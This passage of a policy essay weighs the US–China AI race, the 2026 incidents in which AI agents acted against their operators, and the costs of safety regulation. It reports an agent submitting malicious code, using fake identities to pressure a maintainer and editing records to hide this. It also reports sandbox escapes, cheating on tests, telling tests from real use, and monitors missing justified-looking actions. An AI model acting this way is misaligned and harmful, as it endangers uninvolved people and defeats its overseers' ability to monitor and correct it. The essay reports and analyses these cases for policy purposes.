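Which of the two dilemmas applies depends on the stakes. The RAND paper *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) concludes that countries face a prisoner's dilemma if the expected gain from getting ahead is greater than the shared risk, and can otherwise settle on caution. The LessWrong forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* puts the dividing line at a 10 percent risk of doom if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good,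 and at 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. How much a country would hate to lose does not move that line, but it does affect how sure each country needs to be that the other will be cautious, which is why *R* matters so much to the decision to join.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose deterring rivals with the threat of sabotage. They expect that a state that saw a rival making a bid for AI dominance would hack the project or, as a last resort, attack its data centers, and that fear of this would discourage such bids. If this worked, countries would gain less of a lead by cheating on a treaty, and even those outside any treaty would be more careful. Sabotage could also start a war between nuclear powers, so they want both sides to make clear in advance what would provoke an attack. However, they are not natural supporters of the innovation-first position, because they say that a policy of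 no restrictions at all, including no required tests and no controls on chip exports, is not credible as national security. The administration's policy does not go that far.

### What the model leaves out

Governments would make this choice more than once. A state can join an agreement, watch its rival, and leave if the rival cheats, and the threat of leaving gives the rival a reason to comply. Abraham and colleagues also study a repeated version, in which both countries start carefully but race from then on if either speeds up. The race is to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military work. They find that both countries can stay careful if this is unlikely to arrive in any one round and if both do better in the meantime by being careful. Once it seems close, little time is left to punish a cheat, so the threat no longer deters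 cheating, which is a reason to negotiate early.

More countries would make an agreement harder to keep. If four rivals each had an independent 90 percent chance of complying, the chance that all four complied would be only about 66 percent. The necessary cut in risk would rise from 1.7 points to about 4. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that the least cautious developer could decide the outcome for everyone. They also expect better algorithms to eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which an agreement between two governments could not prevent.

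The model simplifies in favor of refusal by assuming that a state that refuses never falls behind. Rendall and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees the US would win a race. If refusing still left a 20 percent chance of a Chinese lead, the necessary cut at even odds of compliance would fall from 7 points to 5.

The model also leaves out the rival's fear of losing control, which may be its most important omission. A control failure would hurt China too, so if its leaders thought one was likely, they would have their own reason to comply. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) include both countries' fears in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which wants a ban on superintelligence. They assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. For two evenly matched enemies who are fairly sure superintelligence is possible, their formulas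 imply that each will pause if the other does, once losing control is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Once losing control is about 9 times as bad as winning is good, each will pause even if the other races.

The country that is ahead has less to gain from cutting corners and will pause more readily, while the one behind may see cheating as its only chance. The United States could therefore be right both to want a pause and to distrust a Chinese promise to keep it.

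There is little evidence about what China's leaders believe. The LessWrong post mentions that Xi Jinping referred to loss of control in a recent speech, but its author was unsure what to make of this. Rendall and colleagues say that China is not obviously trying to beat the US to superintelligence, at least in public, but that it might feel compelled to if the idea of a race takes hold. If they are right, an American government that refuses limits because it expects China to race could help cause that race.

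## What tests and incidents show about control

Whether refusing limits is wise depends partly on how likely people are to lose control of AI. Nobody can measure that directly, but researchers can test current models, and in 2026 they could also study a growing number of real incidents in which AI agents did things their operators had not approved.

### What the scientific assessments concluded

According to the first *International AI Safety Report*, experts' views of loss of control ranged from implausible to likely, and some thought even a modest likelihood deserved attention because the consequences could be so severe. But *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) quotes the report's finding of a "broad consensus" that general-purpose AI at the time lacked the capabilities to pose this risk.

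The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (May 2024) called the likelihood of extreme control failures "highly contentious." Researchers saw only modest progress toward the relevant capabilities between then and the full report in January 2025.

An official reading this in February 2025 could fairly conclude that no existing model was about to escape. But Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues warned that managing a loss of control might require substantial preparation. A government that planned to wait until the experts agreed needed some reason to think it would still have time to prepare.

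The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published a year later, found that the capabilities that could undermine human control had improved in tests. Some models could tell a test from real use, and some could cheat on performance tests and learn to hide their plans to do so. Bengio's group still found too little evidence to determine whether these abilities and tendencies would grow into a risk of losing control. The group also found it hard to say how dangerous a model must be to justify mandatory measures, the question behind the Seoul ministers' thresholds.

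The 2026 edition therefore gives no grounds for being sure that people will lose control of AI, or that they will not. It came out in February 2026, before most of the incidents that have since dominated the discussion.

### Agents that acted against their operators' wishes

Most of the known incidents of 2026 happened to careful companies or government laboratories. If AI is a tool whose danger depends on who holds it, such organizations should have little to fear from their own models.

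OpenAI began publishing cases under a new disclosure framework in September, starting with six (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By October 16 it had published 19, most of them from May or June, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI rated two of the last four "critical," but it did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

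In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government did not hear about it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that the prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable."

The 19 cases do not show how often agents misbehave, because OpenAI decides what to publish and outsiders do not know how many agents ran without trouble. OpenAI also left out at least one case, in which its agents had made over 15,000 edits to a German-language coding wiki since mid-May. After outside researchers documented the edits, OpenAI said it had not disclosed the episode because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared," according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*.

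Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' work and found nothing else as serious.

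That is good evidence that severe incidents were rare in Anthropic's own testing and training. It is weaker evidence about how Claude behaves when it has the opportunity to cause one, since most of the transcripts showed no sign of internet access. Anthropic also used Claude to review the 9.2 million that did, so the result depends partly on how reliably Claude reviewed its own behavior.

### The British test of July 2026

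The best-documented incident happened at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which Britain had renamed after the Paris summit. In a security challenge, the institute asked AI agents to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. It tested seven models in 122 runs. To measure the models' full capabilities, it let them use the internet and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity.

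UK AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unapproved actions that agents took against real people and organizations in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer. When someone questioned the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

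The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting harm. The institute stopped all the runs within an hour of its first alert, but the behavior had begun three days earlier. It wrote that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and depended on human vigilance.

Mythos 5 acted this way in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). This rate doesn't carry over to ordinary use, because the public versions of such models have their filters on, and because in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to think the challenge had no permitted solution. The mistake only partly explains the behavior, since the agent sometimes did the same thing when it had everything it needed to solve the challenge properly.

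Researchers at the institute then tried to find out why it happened. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the model's summary of its own work, which it had been relying on just before the attack, and added facts indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue in a simulation with no internet connection or asked it directly about the attack.

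With about four added facts, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that attacking would harm a real person and was outside the task. But even with sixteen, it attacked every time the researchers let it continue. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs.

Five of the six other models in this comparison also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that an attack would cause harm. This makes asking an AI system what is acceptable a less reliable way to check it, because a model can give the right answer and then do something else during a long task.

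Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in a kind of motivated reasoning. It often gave poor reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated, and the clearly invalid ones all favored continuing the attack. The researchers suspect that training had rewarded finishing tasks too strongly, but they had no access to the training details and describe their evidence as indirect.

Defenders of the tool assumption can point out that humans made this possible, since the institute chose to open the internet connection and remove the filters. The agent was also pursuing the goal its testers had set, which is consistent with David Sacks's remark that models do not choose their own objectives. But Vance's comparison was to a saber that is dangerous only in the wrong hands, and this agent was run by a government institute that specializes in AI safety, where nobody wanted to attack anyone.

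The incidents therefore weaken the tool assumption considerably, at least as a guide to policy. Keeping powerful models away from criminals and rival states is still worthwhile, but it would not have prevented any of these cases. None was a loss of control as either edition of the safety report defines it, because people could still stop the agents. They show how present systems behave and give only indirect evidence of what a much more capable system might do.

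### Whether engineers can fix the problem

The repair assumption has better support. Anthropic tests whether its models stay inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep an AI system away from everything else. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios. Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, did so in 3.1 percent, Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic rated the new model's risk of unsafe high-stakes behavior as low.

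The British researchers saw a similar drop. They built 100 simulated security challenges and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
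| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |

Anthropic's models improved greatly after Mythos 5, but OpenAI's got worse as they became more capable. The zero for GPT-5.5 is also less reassuring than it looks, because when that model held back, it usually said the attack would be difficult. A model that refrains only because it expects to fail may try once it is more capable. The newer Claude models mostly reasoned that the attack would be harmful or outside the task.

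The result for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret for a different reason. In 89 percent of runs, it correctly wrote in its reasoning that the results it was seeing were fabricated, so it may have attacked because it thought nobody could get hurt.

The good results are also hard to interpret. Mythos 5 considered whether it was in an alignment test (a test of whether it would behave as intended) in only 2 percent of the simulated challenges, while the newer Claude models did so far more often. If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, its score is weak evidence of how it will behave when it doesn't suspect one. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from greater suspicion.

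By a rough calculation, a model's suspicion that it is being tested could account for a large drop in measured misbehavior. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, and otherwise misbehaves 39 percent of the time, as Mythos 5 did in Anthropic's sandbox. To score 3.1 percent, it would have to suspect a test in about 92 percent of scenarios. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in a different test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases.

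This worst case is probably too pessimistic, because Anthropic had strong reasons to work on the problem directly, but the scores alone can't rule it out. Anthropic acknowledges that the model's suspicion makes its real-world behavior harder to predict.

Engineers have had clearer success controlling the environments AI systems run in. UK AISI suspended its riskiest cyber tests, restricted internet access, set up live monitoring and changed how it designs its evaluations. By October 1 it was able to resume most of the work, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

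OpenAI also tightened its controls after its models hacked into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards for what it does) on its latest models meant for release, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

These repairs limit what a badly behaved agent can reach, but they don't make it behave better. They also work best if people can see what the agent is doing, which so far people mostly can. Recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and in the models' written reasoning, as Rein (2026) pointed out in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, a post for the testing organization METR.

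This could change. UK AISI concluded in December that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor were weakening. Motivated reasoning by models also makes monitoring harder. In one incident at Anthropic, the company's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning made them look justified.

Some results support confidence that AI can be controlled. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory, and found no confirmed case. But the models, which included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Opus 4.5, were older than Mythos 5.

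The evidence supports the repair assumption for faults that people can see and reproduce. For example, a new classifier let Anthropic bring Fable back. The evidence supports the assumption much less for faults that appear only when a model detects no signs that it is being tested. OpenAI wrote in September that "we cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace" with capabilities.

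### How much AI is speeding up AI research

Even imperfect repairs may be enough if AI improves slowly. Sudden improvement would most likely come from AI taking over the work of building better AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. In the autumn of 2026, two leading developers published measurements of how far this had gone and reached rather different conclusions.

OpenAI announced on September 6 that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern," a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. Until June, its AI agents worked fewer total hours than its human researchers, but by mid-August they were doing 3.1 workdays for every one a researcher did.

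A second report under the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), dated November 18, estimated how often the agents succeeded. In October they completed without any help 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75 percent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. The median researcher was by then using $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, compared with a little over $600 in August.

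Google DeepMind reported in October that AI had not significantly sped up its progress. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The company's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, beat the trend, and the company attributed this to more computing power and organizational investment (Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026).

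The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the companies mostly measured different things. OpenAI's figures for usage and completed tasks can rise steeply while its models improve no faster than before. Even if agents finish the coding in an hour, researchers may still have to wait for computing power or for someone to decide which experiment to run. OpenAI gave the same warning about its September figures. It also sells these agents, so it has a commercial reason to report that they are useful.

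Google DeepMind's position soon became less clear. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the laboratory, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains in an interview published on November 29. He may have been using the term loosely, or referring to work done after the October report.

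These reports moderately support the gradual-progress assumption for now, though OpenAI's reports describe a process that is speeding up. Sacks had argued in 2025 that people still had to prompt models heavily and check their work, and that remained partly true. At OpenAI, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. But the unaided success rate on shorter tasks had doubled in seven months, and OpenAI was aiming for a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

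Steady progress can also be fast, and the assumption depends on people noticing problems and responding in time. The record on this is mixed. The incidents of 2026 were the kind of early warning an optimist would expect from systems too weak to do much damage, and both UK AISI and OpenAI changed their practices within weeks of learning of them.

Anthropic's fourth incident happened in January, but the company did not discover it until August, after its first search had missed the relevant transcripts. By the UN scientific panel's estimate, the length of software tasks that agents could handle would have doubled or tripled in those seven months. UK AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admitted that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced." If a government body set up to watch frontier AI can fall behind, less specialized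 regulators probably will too.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also doubts that there will be enough time. In September he called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to make safety rules mandatory, according to Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026). Sacks's complaint about the motives of companies that ask for regulation also applies to OpenAI, but Pachocki knows its unreleased systems far better than any official does.

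### The case for confidence

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make a stronger argument for gradual change in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to be transformative, and their position is between expecting superintelligence to remake society and defending the status quo. They think AI's capabilities will keep improving quickly, but that the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organizations change. A hospital with a better diagnostic model, for example, still has to test it, train its doctors and work out who is responsible for mistakes.

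This is a better basis for assuming gradual progress than the one Sacks offered, because it does not depend on the models improving slowly. Kapoor and colleagues take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they don't assume that this would lead to superintelligence.

They also call societal resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks, and the British incident is a good example of it. The model's training failed to prevent the attack, but ordinary caution stopped it. The maintainer rejected the malicious code, as careful maintainers do, and someone else who suspected the code opened it only in a secure, isolated environment.

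Their argument is weakest inside the AI companies, which change quickly. OpenAI's agents went from working less than its researchers to working three times as much in about one summer. The British and Anthropic incidents, like the Hugging Face breach, happened during testing, so slow adoption by hospitals and banks would not have prevented them. A more capable agent that escaped from a developer's own network could do harm before any customer bought it.

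Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. This is a reason to doubt that AI will soon run a laboratory by itself. It also fits OpenAI's finding that its researchers hardly used agents for high-level planning.

The same gap may make AI harder to control, though. A computer can check whether a program runs, but nobody has a comparable check for whether a model will behave well when it doesn't suspect it is being tested. If AI mostly speeds up work with checkable answers, it could improve capabilities faster than it improves the research that the repair assumption relies on.

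Kapoor and colleagues want institutions reformed so that society can cope with rapid advances in AI. Their reasons for confidence are partly reasons for governments to start that work now.

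## What safety rules cost in competitiveness

A government that takes loss of control seriously could still reasonably reject safety rules if they slowed American companies enough to give China the lead. In the worked model, *k* stood for this drawback, and its value of 10 was only an illustration. There is little real evidence about its size, but what exists shows that some rules reduce competitiveness far more than others.

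### Five kinds of rule

The phrase "safety restrictions" covers rules that ask very different things of a developer.

| Rule | Main cost to the developer | Effect on the pace of frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety policy | Staff time, some loss of secrecy | Almost none |
| Reporting incidents | Staff time, embarrassment, legal exposure | Almost none |
| Testing before release | Testers, computing power, later sales | Delays release more than research |
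| Licensing | Waiting, and not knowing what the regulator will decide | Depends on how fast and predictable the regulator is |
| A cap on capability | The models the company may not build | Slows it by design |

Only a cap is meant to slow frontier AI development. A company can publish a policy or report an accident while its researchers carry on as before. Even the administration's holds on Fable and GPT-5.6 did not stop Anthropic or OpenAI from training their next models.

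A safety rule's cost also depends on its details, as two California bills show. SB 1047, which never became law, would have required yearly independent audits and incident reports within 72 hours, with penalties of up to 10 percent of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. SB 53, the transparency law that replaced it, gives companies 15 days to report incidents and caps penalties at $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a model trained with $300 million of computing, the maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million under SB 53, compared with $30 million under SB 1047.

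### What compliance costs

In 2023, while governments were still negotiating the EU's AI Act, the AI governance nonprofit The Future Society published its *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis*. The analysis used the European Parliament's draft, which had the heaviest requirements, and estimated that compliance would cost between 0.07 and 1.34 percent of the total investment in a general-purpose model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The group wanted stricter rules, so it had some reason to favor low figures, though it described its assumptions as very conservative.

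*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites much higher estimates, one of up to 17 percent of the cost of an AI system and another of up to €400,000 for some types of system. Much of the difference between estimates is probably due to system size, since fixed costs matter more for a small system. A €400,000 bill would be 17 percent of the cost of a system built for about €2.4 million, but 0.1 percent of a €400 million training program. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) puts individual training programs for this year's frontier models in the hundreds of millions of dollars, and cites projections of one to three billion dollars per model for late 2027.

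SB 53 applies to about five to eight companies, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*. The nearest official estimate for similar duties is the Commerce Department's figure for Biden's reporting rule, which came to roughly 330 hours per company a year if fifteen companies had to file. Such estimates may well be too low. For a California rule on privacy risk assessments, the state expected 120 hours in the first year. Two language models acting as compliance officers projected 400 to 580 hours, according to AEI's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*.

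Language models are a weak source for this. But even if compliance took five times as long as the Commerce Department estimated, a company would need about 1,650 hours a year, or roughly one full-time employee. At $300 an hour, that would cost about $500,000, less than 0.2 percent of a $300 million training program. SB 53 requires more than Biden's rule did, including a published safety framework, though most of the largest developers had already promised at Seoul to publish one.

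Counting hours of compliance work leaves out some of the burden of safety rules. A company that publishes its safety thresholds reveals something about its methods to competitors and gives anyone who sues it a standard to hold it to. These effects are hard to measure, but they are a fair reason to treat the low estimates with some caution.

A rule that covers many firms can be expensive in total even if each firm pays a modest amount. AB 1018, a California bill on automated decisions, used such broad definitions that the State Water Board warned it could cover Excel workbooks. AEI's *The hidden price tag of California's AI oversight bill* again used language models to estimate the cost, and put it at $2 million to $6 million per firm over ten years. The figures are rough, but the total cost of a law that covers thousands of ordinary businesses clearly differs from that of a law that covers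 eight AI developers.

Compliance may also get cheaper as AI improves. *Automated Compliance* (2026), a working paper from the Institute for Law & AI, suggests that legislators write "automatability triggers" into laws, so that a duty takes effect only once AI tools can do the compliance work. These triggers would help small firms with record-keeping. They suit rules against deceptive AI less well, because an AI system would produce the evidence that AI systems are following the rules.

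### What the GDPR did to apps and startups

The closest thing to a measurement of how technology rules affect innovation comes from the GDPR, the European privacy law that Vance criticized in Paris. It took effect in May 2018 and applies to anyone who handles the personal data of people in the EU.

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store each quarter from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time GDPR took effect, and the rate of new releases fell by 47 percent. The losses included apps that people would have wanted, since the number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell almost as much as the total. This suggests that developers could not tell in advance which ideas would succeed. The researchers estimated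 that consumers would eventually lose about 32 percent of the value they got from apps. Of the 650 German developers they surveyed, one in seven had removed an app and one in eleven had decided not to launch one they had built.

The loss of existing apps is the weaker finding. In a reply published by the University of Oxford (2022), Kollnig and Binns pointed out that Google had begun its first big purge of outdated apps at about the same time. More than 116,000 apps disappeared from Google's store on a single day, over a month before the law took effect, and Apple's store had no comparable drop.

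The evidence for a fall in new apps is stronger, because Janßen and colleagues also found it on Apple's store, where Google's purge cannot explain it. But they concede that they had trouble finding apps the law did not affect, since it covers any developer with European users. Without such apps for comparison, they cannot rule out that the app market was slowing anyway.

*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) used American venture capital deals as a comparison group. It subtracted the change in American deals after GDPR took effect in May 2018 from the change in European deals. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes trends that affect both places. The paper's first version covered only about four months under the law and found that, relative to the US, Europe had 17.6 percent fewer deals a week and 39.6 percent less money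 per deal.

The published version used data from January 2014 to April 2019 and found 26.1 percent fewer deals a month. The drop was about 31 percent for ventures that relied heavily on data, and it was larger in the first six months than in the next six, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). If some investors moved their money from Europe to the United States, the method counts both the European loss and the American gain, so it overstates how much investment fell overall. A government that cares about competitiveness would still worry about that shift. A follow-up, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025), found that American investors also became less likely to lead European deals or to fund them alone.

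### Why the results transfer poorly to frontier AI

This is fairly good evidence that the GDPR left Europe with fewer new companies. Vance was right that the law hurt small firms, but we can infer little from that about frontier safety rules.

The GDPR applied to people working alone as well as to large companies, and it limited how they could earn money. Among the German developers who relied on advertising, 38 percent reported lower revenue. SB 53 puts its main duties on companies with over $500 million in annual revenue and does not restrict what they sell. Apps are cheap to make, so a few thousand euros of legal work can decide whether anyone makes one, but a company that can afford a $300 million training run will not abandon it because it has to write a safety policy.

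Jia suggested that some investors held back because enforcement varied between European countries and nobody was sure what counted as compliance. Similar uncertainty would probably be a problem under any rule that leaves a lot to officials' discretion. The government's hold on Fable was worse than SB 53 in this respect, because Anthropic could not know what would bring the controls back.

### Other explanations for Europe's lag

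In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, Columbia law professor Anu Bradford (2024) attributes America's lead over Europe in producing technology giants to "more foundational features" of the US legal and technological system, rather than to Europe's strict rules. Europe's market is fragmented, so startups face new languages and laws at each border they expand across. Europe also has shallower capital markets, its bankruptcy laws punish failure more harshly, and it attracts fewer talented immigrants.

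The timing supports Bradford. Google, Amazon and Facebook were dominant long before the GDPR took effect in May 2018, so the law cannot have created the American lead. It may have widened that lead, though, and Bradford does not refute the venture capital results, which concern what changed after the law.

Fragmentation is also partly a regulatory problem. Twenty-seven sets of national rules are expensive to follow even if each is mild, which partly supports Trump's complaint about fifty sets of state AI laws. But this is an argument for a single federal AI safety law rather than no law.

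### Europe's delay of its own AI Act

European governments have come to share part of Vance's concern. In June 2026 they gave final approval to the Digital Omnibus on AI, the first substantive amendment to the AI Act. It came into force on July 27, six days before many of the act's rules for high-risk systems would have begun to apply. The main dates are now:

- December 2, 2026, for two new bans, on AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent and on those that make child sexual abuse material;
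- December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026, for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit and policing;
- August 2, 2028, a year later than planned, for high-risk AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery.

The delay gives Europe's standards committee time to publish the standards that will explain how to comply, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). Companies had a fair complaint, because a firm that has to obey a rule before anyone has explained how must pay lawyers to guess what it requires, and this makes nobody safer. The European Commission also proposed to cut paperwork, for example by dropping a standard plan for monitoring systems after sale.

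However, the amendment repealed nothing already in force, as the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* points out. Europe therefore kept the duties for general-purpose models, which cover frontier developers, and postponed the rules for employers, banks and device makers. If European governments had thought that frontier safety rules were what most held back their economies, they would probably have relaxed those first.

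### How far ahead the United States is

Whether a delay matters depends on how far the United States is ahead of China. Most estimates put this lead at a few months. They usually compare the best open-weight models, many of which are Chinese, with the best closed models, mostly American.

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on January 20, 2025, the day Trump revoked Biden's reporting order. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that R1 matched a score a closed model had first reached 130 days earlier. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, the gap was 64 days. By December 3 it had grown to 93 days, because no better open model had appeared. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI, which uses its own capability index, puts the average lag of open models since January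 2026 at four months.

Not all measures show the same trend. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that the gap was smallest around the time of R1 and is larger now. It puts open models 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Developers cannot train on questions they have never seen, so the private results are probably the better guide to what the models can do. American companies also have stronger unreleased models, which would make the true lead even longer.

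None of these measures shows that deregulation widened the US lead. Chinese developers came within a few months of the frontier while Biden's order was in force, and they are still within several months of it almost two years after Trump revoked the order. American rules on frontier AI were so light throughout that they can't explain much of any change in the lead.

### What produced the lead

Computing power is a better explanation. The US has about nine times as much of it for AI as China, according to *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), an analysis for the research organization Forethought. American companies also have the capital to buy more, while the cost of a leading training run has been growing by a factor of about 3.5 a year.

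Export controls have kept many of the best chips out of China. They also restrict American companies, which lose sales because of them, so at least one kind of regulation has probably lengthened the US lead. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in late November that the controls and a crackdown on distillation might leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

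Chinese developers have partly made up for having fewer chips by using them more efficiently. Federal agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on the output of American models, but analysts told Fortune that this was not the only explanation for their progress (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening*).

How much a safety rule would hurt American competitiveness depends partly on how much Chinese companies copy from American ones. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that what matters is how large the gap between American and Chinese models would be if American companies slowed down. They separate capabilities that China develops at home from those it gets from the US, for example through distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. The more China depends on American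 models, the more an American slowdown would slow China too. For example, Chinese companies can't distill an American model before its developer releases it.

### Delays and slowdowns

The 30-day review in Trump's June order delays each model by about a third of the 93-day gap. That delay does not add up from one model to the next, and researchers can keep working during the review. A rule that slowed research itself by 10 percent would be much more serious, because it would set research back about five weeks in the first year and another five each year after that.

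A cap on development is the real test of the argument that safety rules hold the US back. Parrack thinks the US could accept even a cap without undue harm to its national security. He assumes that slowing down would be good for safety and examines only the effect on security. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart. He estimates that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast, since researchers cannot run every step in parallel. By the same estimate, an American laboratory that limited its research to 57 percent of its computing power, or twice its counterpart's total, would still move about 1.4 times as fast. It could use the rest for safety work and customers.

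He adds that racing wastes time. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release have set OpenAI back weeks to months, and the company has had to notify more than 100 organizations about misbehavior by its agents. A steadier pace that avoided some of those failures might lose very little time.

Parrack's figures are rough, and his argument depends on the American advantage in chips lasting. It would weaken if China pooled its companies' computing power while American companies kept theirs separate, or if the export controls failed. A lead is also worth little if China can steal the finished model, and Parrack says the leading laboratories are not on course to secure themselves against a hostile state. He has shown that a cap need not give China the lead, but not that the United States would give up little by adopting one.

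A cap is therefore the only safety rule that could plausibly end the US lead, and officials are right to demand strong evidence before accepting one. The GDPR shows that a broad rule can also do measurable damage, mostly to small firms, and Europe's delay shows that setting deadlines before the standards are ready adds to the burden. There is no comparable evidence that publishing safety policies, reporting incidents or testing a handful of frontier models before release would change which country is ahead.
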